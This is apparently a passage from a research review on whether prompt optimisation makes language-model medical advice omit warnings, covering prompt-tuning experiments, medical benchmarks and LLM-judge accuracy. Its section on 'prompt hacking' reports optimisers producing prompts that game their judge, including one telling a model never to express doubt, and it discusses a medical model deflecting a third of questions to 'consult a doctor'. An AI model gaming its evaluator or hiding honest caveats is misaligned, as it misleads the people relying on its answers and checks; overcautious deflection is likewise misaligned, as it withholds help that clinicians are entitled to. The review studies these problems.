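They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three public tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt contained one sentence for each of these requirements:

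- respond with a single JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) and nothing else
- cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs (HotpotQA only)
- answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the information
- keep the answer to 20 words or fewer

The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt, but they received only one score. On the question-answering tasks, that score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Each optimiser ran three times on each task, for 27 runs in total. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the new prompts. Simple programs, not human or AI judges, checked the requirements.

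For each requirement, Han and Kim counted the new violations, meaning test items that satisfied it under the starting prompt but not under the optimised one. They also counted repairs, which are the reverse. Their main measure was

net regression = (new violations − repairs) / all test items

When they ran the starting prompt twice to measure random variation, new violations never exceeded 0.7% of items.

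By this measure, the worry seemed justified on HotpotQA. Exact match rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on the optimiser, but citation validity worsened by 10.7 to 41.6 points. The model also broke the length limit and failed to abstain more often. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, while the model became slightly better at abstaining and stayed within the length limit. Scores on IFEval hardly changed, since the starting prompt already achieved 91%.

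### Why the citations disappeared

The different kinds of violation rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, so Han and Kim suspected a common cause, which they found was the length of the answers. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and the study capped every question-answering response at 200 tokens, so many responses ended before the object appeared. Under the preregistered rules, a response without a readable object counted as violating every applicable content requirement.

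Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from responses like these. When Han and Kim counted only the questions for which both prompts had produced a readable object, the citations were slightly better after optimisation, by about 2 to 3 points. They then reran the same HotpotQA prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA result (%) | Cap in tokens | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
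|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Responses without a readable object | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Responses without a readable object | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net regression in citations | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression in citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
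| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 200 | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 1,024 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 |

When the cap was raised from 200 to 1,024 tokens, every response contained a readable object, and net regression on citations, abstention and length was at most half a point. MIPROv2, which had looked worst at the lower cap, had the highest exact match at the higher one.

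The result at 200 tokens is a real instance of the trade-off in the 1,000-case example. The same cap applied during the search, and a response that stopped before giving its answer scored zero. The optimisers still selected prompts that left up to 47% of test responses without an answer, because reasoning first improved the other responses by more than enough to make up for the zeros.

Deletion explains few of the increases in violations. The requirement's key phrase was still in the optimised prompt in 61 of 63 combinations of run and requirement, and violations had increased in 27 of those 61. But the check only searched for the phrase itself, so it could not detect whether a rewrite had weakened the sentence around it or contradicted it elsewhere.

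The instruction to output only JSON did lose out to the rest of the prompt. Even at 1,024 tokens, between 26% and 62% of responses opened with visible reasoning, compared with 3% for the starting prompt. Responses to the starting prompt had also broken the rule, but in a less harmful way, usually by wrapping the JSON object in formatting marks that a program can strip out.

### Two simple gates and what they cost

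Han and Kim also tried two gates to protect the unscored requirements. They decided in advance that a gate had to cut new violations by at least half while losing no more than one point on the target metric, which is a fairly demanding standard. Neither gate met it on the question-answering tasks.

After the search, the selection gate rechecked the top three prompts from each run on the validation questions and 50 additional unanswerable ones. It rejected any prompt with a net regression above zero on any requirement. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 optimised prompts and returned the starting prompt in all nine runs, so the entire improvement in accuracy disappeared. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 50% to 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

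The rule was too strict for the amount of data. With 150 to 200 questions, one changed answer could disqualify a prompt. In three HotpotQA runs, even the starting prompt failed when the gate compared it with its own earlier results. The gate also tested every HotpotQA prompt with a 200-token cap, so it rejected prompts for a fault that a higher cap would have removed.

During the search, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any answer that violated an applicable requirement, and the optimiser received a description of the violation. On HotpotQA, this reduced exact match by 6 points for GEPA and 14 for TextGrad. The share of GEPA's responses that contained only valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, but mostly by less than half. One TextGrad run nearly met the standard. It removed over 90% of new violations and gained 1.7 points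 of exact match, but the uncertainty range for that gain included losses slightly larger than the permitted one point.

MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. That prompt broke the JSON rule on more than 90% of questions, so it scored almost zero under the gate, and Han and Kim couldn't determine why no other prompt replaced it. Their gates were deliberately crude, and the failures don't rule out better designs. But they illustrate how a trivial formatting fault counts as much as a serious omission when any violation reduces an answer's score to zero.

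### How far this carries over to medical warnings

Han and Kim's results count against the broad claim that optimisation erodes whatever the metric doesn't score. Compliance with the content requirements held up once the responses had room to finish, and they conclude that their broad hypothesis "is not supported". The results support the narrower claim that optimisation can change the form of an answer in a way that causes losses under a tight length limit.

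The abstention requirement is the closest parallel to a conditional warning because it applies only to some questions. The optimisers used only answerable questions, and the metric scored every abstention on them as zero. Yet at 1,024 tokens, the model abstained correctly on 88% to 90% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions after optimisation, compared with 89% before. If medical warnings behave similarly, an explicit instruction to give them could survive a search that never rewards it.

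That extension is an inference, and the study has several limitations. It used one model to answer the questions, and a planned replication with an open model didn't take place. Each search made at most 500 calls to that model and tried between one and ten distinct prompts, fewer than the optimisers' original papers allowed. A longer search would have more chances to lose a warning. Han and Kim also estimate that, under plausible assumptions, their design could reliably detect only regressions of about 15 points or more. A prompt that removed a pregnancy warning from 5% of the answers that needed it would be a serious problem in a clinic but could have gone unnoticed here. They also ran the analyses that found the optimisers weren't at fault after seeing the first results, although the rerun at 1,024 tokens is a fairly direct test of the explanation.

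The requirements were also easier to preserve than many medical ones. Each had its own sentence in a short prompt, and "UNANSWERABLE" is a single fixed response. A medical prompt may include only the instruction "consider contraindications", leaving the model to work out which drug poses which danger to which patient.

The length problem probably affects medical advice too. If a tuned prompt makes the model explain its reasoning first and list its cautions last, a cap on answer length could cut off the cautions but leave the recommendation. A program can detect a missing JSON object immediately, but a patient who reads a recommended drug and dose may not realise that the rest of the answer is missing. Developers can easily check for this by recording how many answers reach the cap.

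### Prompts that exploit their metric

Citing a paragraph title did not lower the exact-match score of Han and Kim's model. A caveat should be at greater risk when including it lowers the score, because the search then favours prompts that suppress it.

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, use the term "prompt hacking" for optimised prompts that game their evaluation criteria. They compared TextGrad with their own optimiser, PrefPO, on 148 prompts with explicit constraints. PrefPO improves prompts by having a language model compare pairs of answers. A separate LLM judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for hacking, and 37% of PrefPO's. Both rates are likely too high, because the judge also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts and nobody checked its hacking verdicts against human ones, so the difference between the optimisers is more informative than either rate.

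Most of the hacks that Singhal and colleagues describe tighten a constraint so that the answer is more likely to pass. One changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and another lowered a 300-word limit to 200. These changes keep the scored requirement but restrict the answer in ways the user never requested. In a medical prompt, a needlessly low word limit could leave less room for warnings. TextGrad's prompts also grew to nearly 15 times their original length on average, so any single instruction competes with more text.

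Biddulph and Carroll studied a task in which honest caveats reduced the score. The model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases, and the user asked it to criticise its own answer by listing reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge read the whole response, so frank criticism could lead it to reject a link. The highest-scoring optimised prompt included instructions to declare every link valid and never to "express doubt about your own answer". Under that prompt, the model gave no honest self-criticism in 92% of its responses. The prompt scored 0.63 with the flawed judge, but 0.24 on a measure that assessed the chain without the commentary and rewarded genuine criticism.

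A medical judge could create the same incentive if it gave a recommendation lower marks after reading its risks. This experiment doesn't show whether real medical judges do so or how common the problem is. Biddulph and Carroll had also told the optimiser to look for exploits in most of their runs, including the one that produced this prompt. Without that instruction, GEPA found the exploit much less often in two of their three tasks. On the word-chain task, only one run without the instruction produced prompts under which the model withheld honest criticism more than 60% of the time.

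More encouragingly, they found that optimised prompts usually describe the exploit in plain English, so a person can read the prompt and remove the offending lines. They had a language model do this on the word-chain task. When they told it exactly what to look for, the rate of suppressed criticism fell from 47% to 25%. When they told it just to remove anything that exploited the scoring, the rate fell only to 43%, because the model didn't recognise lines such as "Do NOT include critique" as exploits. Someone reviewing a medical prompt would probably also need a list of the warnings that the answers should contain.

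Reading the prompt also doesn't help when the model already behaves badly without being told to. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself under any system prompt, so there was no need for the optimised prompts to forbid self-criticism. Similarly, if a model already tends to omit a pregnancy warning, a search could select a prompt that contains nothing suspicious, and the answers would still lack the warning.

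## Do tuned prompts make medical answers less safe in practice?

Several medical studies have compared a model's answers under different prompts. Prompts that asked for risks and warnings mostly made the answers safer, but prompts that pushed a model to be more forthcoming or briefer sometimes made them riskier or less complete. None of the studies counted missing contraindications before and after tuning, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether tuning makes answers less safe.

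### A prompt rewritten to stop a model from deflecting

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It retrieves three passages from a library of 87 guideline documents for each question, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, writes an answer from them. Under the original prompt, the model responded to about a third of the test questions by telling the nurse to consult a doctor instead of giving guidance. This is little help in an understaffed clinic, where the nurse may be the only clinician available.

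Ren rewrote the prompt by hand to fix this. The new prompt tells the model to:

- address the user as a trained clinician, without the hedging meant for patients
- treat every clinical question as within its remit, wherever the case is set
- give first-line treatment before advising referral
- name standard drugs and typical doses where appropriate, with a reminder to check them against the local formulary (the list of approved medicines)
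- prefer treatments that are available locally

The prompt also includes instructions to escalate emergencies, admit uncertainty, never invent a dose, and keep answers under 200 words unless a procedure needs more. It doesn't mention contraindications, allergies or drug interactions.

Ren tested the prompts on 312 questions from primary care cases written by nurses in Kenya. An LLM judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer on key-fact recall, the share of facts in an expert's reference answer that the model's answer also contained. Partial mentions got half credit. The judge also labeled an answer "potentially harmful" if it carried a small risk of harm that could often be caught, and "dangerous" if following it would hurt the patient.

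Under the new prompt, deflection fell from 32.7% to 3.2% and key-fact recall doubled from 0.139 to 0.279. Potentially harmful answers rose from 40 (12.8%) to 49 (15.7%), an increase that could easily be chance. Dangerous answers rose from none to one, which was about a choking child. Ren rechecked every answer flagged as dangerous with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which classified this one as standard first aid and the flag as a false alarm.

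The small rise in potentially harmful answers may have occurred only because the model now gave more substantive answers, which could contain errors. If none of the deflections counted as potentially harmful, the rate among the remaining answers fell from 19% (40 of 210) to 16% (49 of 302). But Ren doesn't report how the judge rated the deflections, and sending a patient elsewhere can be harmful when treatment is urgent.

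So tuning the prompt for helpfulness probably reduced this model's omissions overall, and a second test supports this. Ren gave the model the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and used a program to flag answers that strayed from them. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers by their main fault. With the new prompt, refusals fell from 27 to 7 and omissions from 63 to 26, while unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. The omission counts are incomplete because the program was designed to find invented claims and flagged only some of the incomplete answers. They also cover all missing details, not just missing warnings. Even with the new prompt, the answers to the Kenyan questions contained little more than a quarter of the key facts.

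### The same prompt on other models

Ren also ran the same prompts on Gemma 3n, which is about the same size as Gemma 4 E4B, and on Qwen3.5-397B, which is roughly a hundred times larger and far too large for a phone. A third prompt added a structured consultation workflow to the rewritten prompt. The table also includes scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

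| Model and prompt | Key-fact recall | Deflected (%) | Potentially harmful (%) | Flagged dangerous (of 312) | HealthBench score | HealthBench penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 0.139 | 32.7 | 12.8 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.377 |
| Gemma 4, rewritten | 0.279 | 3.2 | 15.7 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 4, with workflow | 0.338 | 1.6 | 17.0 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.385 |
| Gemma 3n, original | 0.297 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.373 |
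| Gemma 3n, rewritten | 0.351 | 0.6 | 31.4 | 11 | 0.110 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 3n, with workflow | 0.389 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 15 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3.5, original | 0.295 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 1 | 0.142 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3.5, rewritten | 0.420 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3.5, with workflow | 0.553 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.336 |

On Gemma 3n, the new prompts roughly doubled the number of dangerous answers. Ren emphasises a larger rise, from 4 flagged answers under the original prompt to 15 under the prompt with the workflow, but this overstates the effect. When Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked the flags, it confirmed all 4 under the original prompt, about 10 of the 11 under the rewritten one, and only about 7 of the 15 under the prompt with the workflow. There is therefore no good evidence that the workflow made the answers more dangerous than the rewritten prompt did.

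In one of the confirmed errors, Gemma 3n recommended a contraindicated drug. Asked about a two-week-old baby with yellow eyes and an infected umbilical cord, it suggested ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that can cause brain damage in jaundiced newborns. A model that deflects the question can't make this mistake, but a prompt that encourages the model to name drugs without telling it to check for contraindications creates more opportunities for it.

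On Qwen3.5, the rewritten prompt also increased potentially harmful answers, from 8.3% to 12.5%, but adding the workflow reduced them to 4.2% and gave the highest recall in the table. Ren argues that a prompt asking for more clinical detail is safe only if the model can supply the detail without making it up. This explanation fits the results reasonably well, although it doesn't explain why the large model did worse with the rewritten prompt and then improved with the workflow.

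Ren chose Gemma 4 for the assistant, even though Gemma 3n, the other small model, had higher recall under every prompt. Gemma 4 gave about half as many potentially harmful answers, and it contradicted its sources or went beyond them in about 3% of answers, compared with more than 6% for Gemma 3n. Ren relied on the rewritten prompt to recover some of the lost helpfulness. The assistant is still a research prototype because a planned field study with nurse-midwives did not happen when funding failed to arrive in time.

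A developer who tuned for the HealthBench score alone would have made the opposite choice and picked Gemma 3n with the workflow, which had the highest score of the six combinations that could run on a phone but also the most answers flagged as dangerous. The score combines credit for meeting desirable criteria with a penalty for doing things an answer should not do. The credit rose with better prompts and larger models, but the penalty stayed between 0.336 and 0.385 in all nine combinations, even though the number of flagged answers ranged from 0 to 15.

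### How much the judge misses

All of these results depend on LLM judges. To choose one for the rubrics, Ren compared five candidates with physicians on 6,853 examples, each consisting of a prompt, an answer and a criterion that the answer either met or didn't. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians and how often it erred in each direction, along with two trivial rules for comparison:

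| Judge | Agreement with physician consensus (%) | Met criteria wrongly rejected (%) | Unmet criteria wrongly passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 3.7 | 55.4 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 7.1 | 44.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 16.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1 | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 29.9 | 18.1 |
| Always "not met" | 14.8 | 100 | 0 |

Because most answers meet most criteria, a judge that marks every criterion "met" agrees with the physicians 85.2% of the time, more often than the judge Ren selected. But it would miss every omitted warning, because an answer that omits a required warning fails the criterion that requires it. The last column is therefore the most important one for omissions. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement of any judge but misses more than half of the unmet criteria.

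Ren's choice, gpt-oss-120b, was a compromise that still passed 32.1% of the criteria physicians considered unmet. GPT-5 passed only 18.1% of them, but it also rejected almost 30% of the criteria the answers had met.

Errors like these shrink the differences between prompts. Let p be the share of criteria that physicians would mark as met. The judge marks as met

0.840 × p + 0.321 × (1 − p) = 0.321 + 0.519 × p

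so if a new prompt reduced p by 10 percentage points, the judge would report a drop of only about 5. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates under both prompts. If the new prompt also made the answers more polished, and the judge were more lenient with polished answers, the drop could look even smaller.

The comparison with physicians also used HealthBench answers, not the assistant's own. No clinician reviewed the assistant's answers. Ren, who isn't a clinician, warns that a model produced the verdicts on dangerous answers and that experts still need to review them.

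### Prompts that ask for safety

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures safety and effectiveness separately. Its Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark has 2,069 open-ended questions in Chinese, covering 26 hospital departments. It uses 17 safety criteria, such as recognising critical illness, avoiding contraindicated drugs and catching fatal drug interactions, and 13 effectiveness criteria, such as diagnosing common diseases and planning follow-up.

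Eight of the safety criteria cover absolute prohibitions, such as drugs that a pregnant woman must not take. An answer scores 1 if it respects the prohibition and 0 if it doesn't. The other safety criteria allow partial credit. For example, a question about a patient with chronic kidney disease might have three rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points. An answer that identifies only the main contraindication gets 5/12, or about 0.42.

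Each case also has a weight w from 1 to 5 that reflects the clinical risk. The score for a track, with s for the score on each case, is

(w₁s₁ + … + w_N s_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

so failing a life-threatening case can cost five times as much as failing a routine one. It is still an average, however, and enough good routine answers can make up for a fatal one.

Wang and colleagues also measured how bad a model's answers get when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They collected ten answers to each of 60 questions. Their "worst-at-k" score is the expected score of the worst of k answers drawn at random from the ten, averaged over the questions. Suppose a model includes an essential warning in nine of its ten answers, and an answer scores 1 with the warning and 0 without it. The average score is 0.9, but the worst-at-k score is 1 − k/10, which is 0.5 for five answers and 0 for ten. The measure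 is useful for warnings because each patient usually sees only one answer and can't know whether it is incomplete. For DeepSeek-R1, the score was around 0.6 to 0.8 for small k and about 0.4 for ten answers.

Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 60 questions with and without a structured system prompt they had written to elicit safe and effective recommendations. Safety and effectiveness scores both improved with the prompt. The evidence was stronger for safety (p < 0.01) than for effectiveness (p < 0.05), and they describe the safety gain as particularly pronounced. A prompt that explicitly asks for safety can therefore improve both safety and effectiveness.

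But DeepSeek-R1 also graded the answers. If the new prompt made its answers more like those it grades as safe, the scores could rise without the advice becoming safer. Wang and colleagues found that its grades agreed with those of cancer specialists almost as well as the specialists' grades agreed with one another, though the specialists did not agree very closely. The 60 questions covered 30 criteria, about two questions each, which is far too few to show whether contraindications in particular improved. Wang and colleagues also report worst-at-k scores only for comparisons between models, so it is unclear whether the structured prompt made bad answers rarer or just improved the typical one.

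The models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGPT, a medical model from the Chinese company Medlinker. On average, they scored 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. MedGPT scored highest overall and was the only model whose safety score was not lower than its effectiveness score, but nine members of the research team work for Medlinker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also look suspicious, because it scored only 0.10 on diagnosing common diseases, which seems more like a technical fault than a lack of medical knowledge. There don't appear to be any published results for newer models on this benchmark.

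Alqahtani and colleagues found a much larger safety improvement when they compared short and long prompts they had written for hospital discharge instructions. Two consultant physicians rated 40 pairs of outputs. They considered 34 of the 40 outputs from the short prompt unsafe, but only 2 of the 40 from the long prompt. The number they considered safe without any changes was 3 with the short prompt and 16 with the long one.

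Most of this improvement probably didn't come from the wording, because each prompt had its own trained copy of the model. The copy trained on the short prompt sometimes wrote about the wrong illness. For a patient with vertigo, it wrote about worsening aphasia (loss of language) and hallucinations. The comparison is therefore partly between a working model and a broken one. The physicians didn't know which model wrote which output, but they could have guessed, because every output from the short-prompt model contained formatting marks that the other model never used.

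Alqahtani and colleagues also compared the two prompts on five models without extra training, using 200 cases. The long prompt helped these models much less than it had helped the trained ones. A measure of how closely the output followed the physician's text rose from 0.131 to 0.169 for GPT-4 and didn't change for Llama 3.2, whereas it had risen from 0.086 to 0.265 in the trained models. The researchers didn't assess safety in this comparison, which is the one that would have isolated the effect of the prompt.

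The long prompt also didn't prevent a dangerous omission. One patient's physician had replaced atenolol with metoprolol, started two blood thinners, lowered the dose of one blood pressure drug and stopped another. The short-prompt model left out all the medication instructions. The long-prompt model mentioned metoprolol and the blood thinners, but not that the patient should stop taking atenolol. Alqahtani and colleagues rightly present this output as the better one, but atenolol and metoprolol are both beta blockers, and a patient who still has atenolol at home might take both, which can slow the heart dangerously.

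Other prompts written for safety have had mixed effects. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark for medical information, tested a prompt that told models to put urgent safety guidance first and to explain any advice to see a doctor. A measure of missing information fell by 0.16 for Claude, 0.13 for Qwen, 0.07 for Llama and 0.02 for GPT-5.4. It rose by 0.02 for DeepSeek, even though the answers became easier to act on. Hua and colleagues' prompt improved how models responded to unsafe plans but not how well they uncovered missing facts. In the conversations about vomiting, the patient's diabetes came up before its scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the prompt and none of three with it. Wu and colleagues' completeness prompt also helped some systems and hurt others.

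### Pressure to be brief

Prompts often ask for short answers, and an automatic search can add that instruction even when nobody asked for it. In *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?*, Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023) tuned prompts for turning doctor-patient conversations into sections of a clinical note. GPT-4 compared each draft with a reference note, suggested improvements to the prompt and rewrote the prompt. The main score, ROUGE, measures how many words the draft shares with the reference and how much of the draft matches, so unnecessary words can lower it.

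For the section on the patient's main complaint, the prompt changed as follows:

| Round | ROUGE-1 score | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.104 | A summary |
| 1 | 0.167 | A concise summary of the main complaint |
| 2 | 0.208 | A succinct summary, as brief as possible, of the main issue only |
| 3 | 0.222 | The same, with standard medical terms |
| 3, alternative version | 0.185 | Also the degree of uncertainty and any symptoms the patient denied |

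Each round of tuning repeated or strengthened the demand for brevity, and the ROUGE score rose. The alternative prompt in the third round asked for uncertainty and denied symptoms, which can matter for safety. Yao and colleagues label it a "bad direction" because its score fell. But the two third-round prompts scored almost the same (0.255 and 0.254) on METEOR, which gives more weight to covering the reference text. The alternative also asked for a different perspective, so the qualifications may not be the reason for its lower ROUGE score.

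Brevity mostly suited these notes. The main complaint in a clinical note is supposed to be a few words long, and the tuned prompts correctly reflected that. Tuning also didn't strip medical content from the notes as a whole. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, a score for matching the medical concepts in the reference rose from 32.8 to 36.9 on average, and from 27.4 to 46.6 in the allergy section. Yao and colleagues did not measure safety, and the models are now several generations old. But the way the search responded to its metric carries over to medical advice. If the reference answers are short and the score penalizes extra words, a search could add the same demands for brevity to a prompt for advice, where the patient may need the extra words.

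More recent work gives only hints about how much important information short answers leave out. *SafeLLM* (2026) tested a prompt that told a model to answer questions with the smallest possible set of sentences copied from a guideline. The answers were concise "but may omit important details", even though the prompt included a label for safety-critical sentences. That description doesn't measure how often details were missing or show how many of them were warnings.

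A prompt can also call for short answers that keep their warnings. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, includes a prompt with instructions to "retain essential qualifications even when asked to be brief", point out missing information and question mistaken premises. All four models tested with it scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark for clinicians' questions. The improvement remained after an adjustment for answer length, so longer answers alone don't explain it. But the score covers many things besides warnings, and the test didn't separate the effect of the line about qualifications from that of the other instructions.

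Ren's rewritten prompt also limited length without an obvious loss, since recall doubled under its 200-word limit. But the prompt changed so many things at once that the limit could still have made the model omit some warnings. A cleaner experiment would change only the requested length and count the warnings that disappear.

### Automatic tuning on medical tasks

No published study seems to have used GEPA or a similar optimiser to tune a prompt for medical advice and then counted the missing warnings. The closest example is probably *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), which used GEPA to improve prompts for finding mistakes in clinical notes. With a tuned prompt, GPT-5 correctly identified whether a note contained an error in 78.5% of cases, compared with 73.7% for an earlier specialised system. In most settings, the improvement also held for notes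 from a source that GEPA had not used for tuning.

Before tuning, one of the prompts had led to many false alarms. GEPA responded by adding instructions to classify conservatively, such as treating acceptable variations in practice as correct. It also added medical details, such as which bacteria to expect in an infection of the heart valves. The tuned prompts therefore contained more medical knowledge than the original, but they also made the model less likely to raise an alarm.

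Whether that is safer depends on how many real errors the prompt misses. Accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, so a prompt that produces ten fewer false alarms but misses five more errors gets a better score. In a hospital, those five missed errors could easily matter more than the ten false alarms. If the metric had counted each missed error three times, the same prompt would have scored worse than the one it replaced, and GEPA would have had no basis for preferring it.

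## How often does medical advice from language models leave out something that matters?

Omissions are common in medical advice from language models, and they make up most of the severe errors in the most detailed recent benchmark. Published rates range from about 3% to 75%, largely because researchers count different things. Counting cases with a severe error gives a much lower rate than counting missing items on a checklist.

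These studies measure omissions but do not show that prompt tuning caused them. Almost all tested each model with a single fixed prompt or none, so they cannot compare a model's answers before and after tuning.

### How NOHARM scores an omission

The most detailed count comes from NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from doctors' written questions to specialists. They started with 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care, altered details that could identify a patient, and kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists also picked ten changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should not have affected the advice. This added 1,000 variants.

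Each case has a long list of actions that a doctor might take. To write the lists, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions, with three physicians rating each one. The three ratings were within two points for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Because the suggestions came from models, a necessary step that all eight overlooked could be absent from the list, and the benchmark would not count it as missing.

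The ratings determine both the type of error and its weight in the score:

| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain, so neither choice is an error | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
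| 1 | Recommending it could cause severe harm | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An LLM judge reads each answer and marks every action on the list as fully, partly or not addressed. A partly addressed action, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

The main score, the severity-weighted F1, combines two quantities:

precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

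recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bad recommendations lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Suppose a case has one action rated 9, two rated 8 and four rated 7, with weights totalling 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that omits only the action rated 9, and recommends nothing harmful, has a recall of 20/44 and an F1 of 0.63. If it instead omits only the four actions rated 7, its recall is 40/44 and its F1 is 0.95. The score therefore falls far more for one critical omission than for several minor ones. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't estimate how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

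### How often models made severe errors

Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four retrieval-augmented clinical tools, and focused on the tools and 20 of the models. The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 31 models and which Gringras cites, 76.6% of all errors, severe or not, were omissions.

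For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. That adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model they tested was better than no advice.

The same figure also makes the error rates less reassuring. An adviser who does nothing leaves out every necessary action, so only about 37% of the cases can contain an action whose omission counts as severe. If all of the worst system's severe errors had been omissions, it would have left out something critical in about two-thirds of those cases (24.6/37). For the best system, the share would have been about 8%. Both are upper limits, since some of the severe errors were errors of commission.

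Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, so they were better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the necessary ones. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in the weaker models. Every model did worse on the variants than on the core cases, even though the correct advice was the same, so an irrelevant detail in the patient's history can change what an answer includes. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and their performance dropped less on the variants than that of the general models.

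### Which omissions NOHARM counts

Wu and colleagues describe these rates as indicators based on their lists, not as estimates of events in clinics. They chose the cases, most of which were puzzling but not urgent, so the rates don't mean that models endanger up to a quarter of real patients.

Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues suspect that neither models nor general physicians treat all of this as part of answering a colleague's question, even when the instructions ask for it. The judge's strictness about implied actions probably raised the count too. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same when Wu and colleagues left out categories of action, such as counselling or medication, one at a time. But this doesn't show how high the omission rates would be without counselling, because every model's rate could fall without changing the ranking.

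NOHARM also has no separate rate for missing contraindications. Recommending a drug that the patient must not take counts as an error of commission. Recommending a suitable drug without a necessary warning counts as an omission only if the warning is on the case's list of actions. The overall omission rate therefore can't show how often answers lack a pregnancy warning.

### Longer prompts, doctors and second models

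Wu and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the errors. The first was a prompt that asked for complete recommendations in about 200 or 500 words. It raised the F1 scores of general models and lowered those of the clinical tools, though the tools as a group still did better than the four best general models with every prompt. The change in F1 doesn't show whether the tools omitted more or recommended more bad actions.

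The second approach was to put a doctor in charge. In the randomised study, each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and use anything they liked for the last two. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but this comparison is less reliable because the two groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases.

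Even with help, the physicians' plans scored below those of leading models working alone. Physicians who used the chat averaged only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case. If they had added all the model's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's.

The third approach was to have models review one another's answers. Wu and colleagues had a model revise its own answer, had a second model revise the first one's, and had one model merge several independent answers. Reviewing another model's answer improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and putting a weak model last could make the advice worse.

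### Missing information in answers to patients

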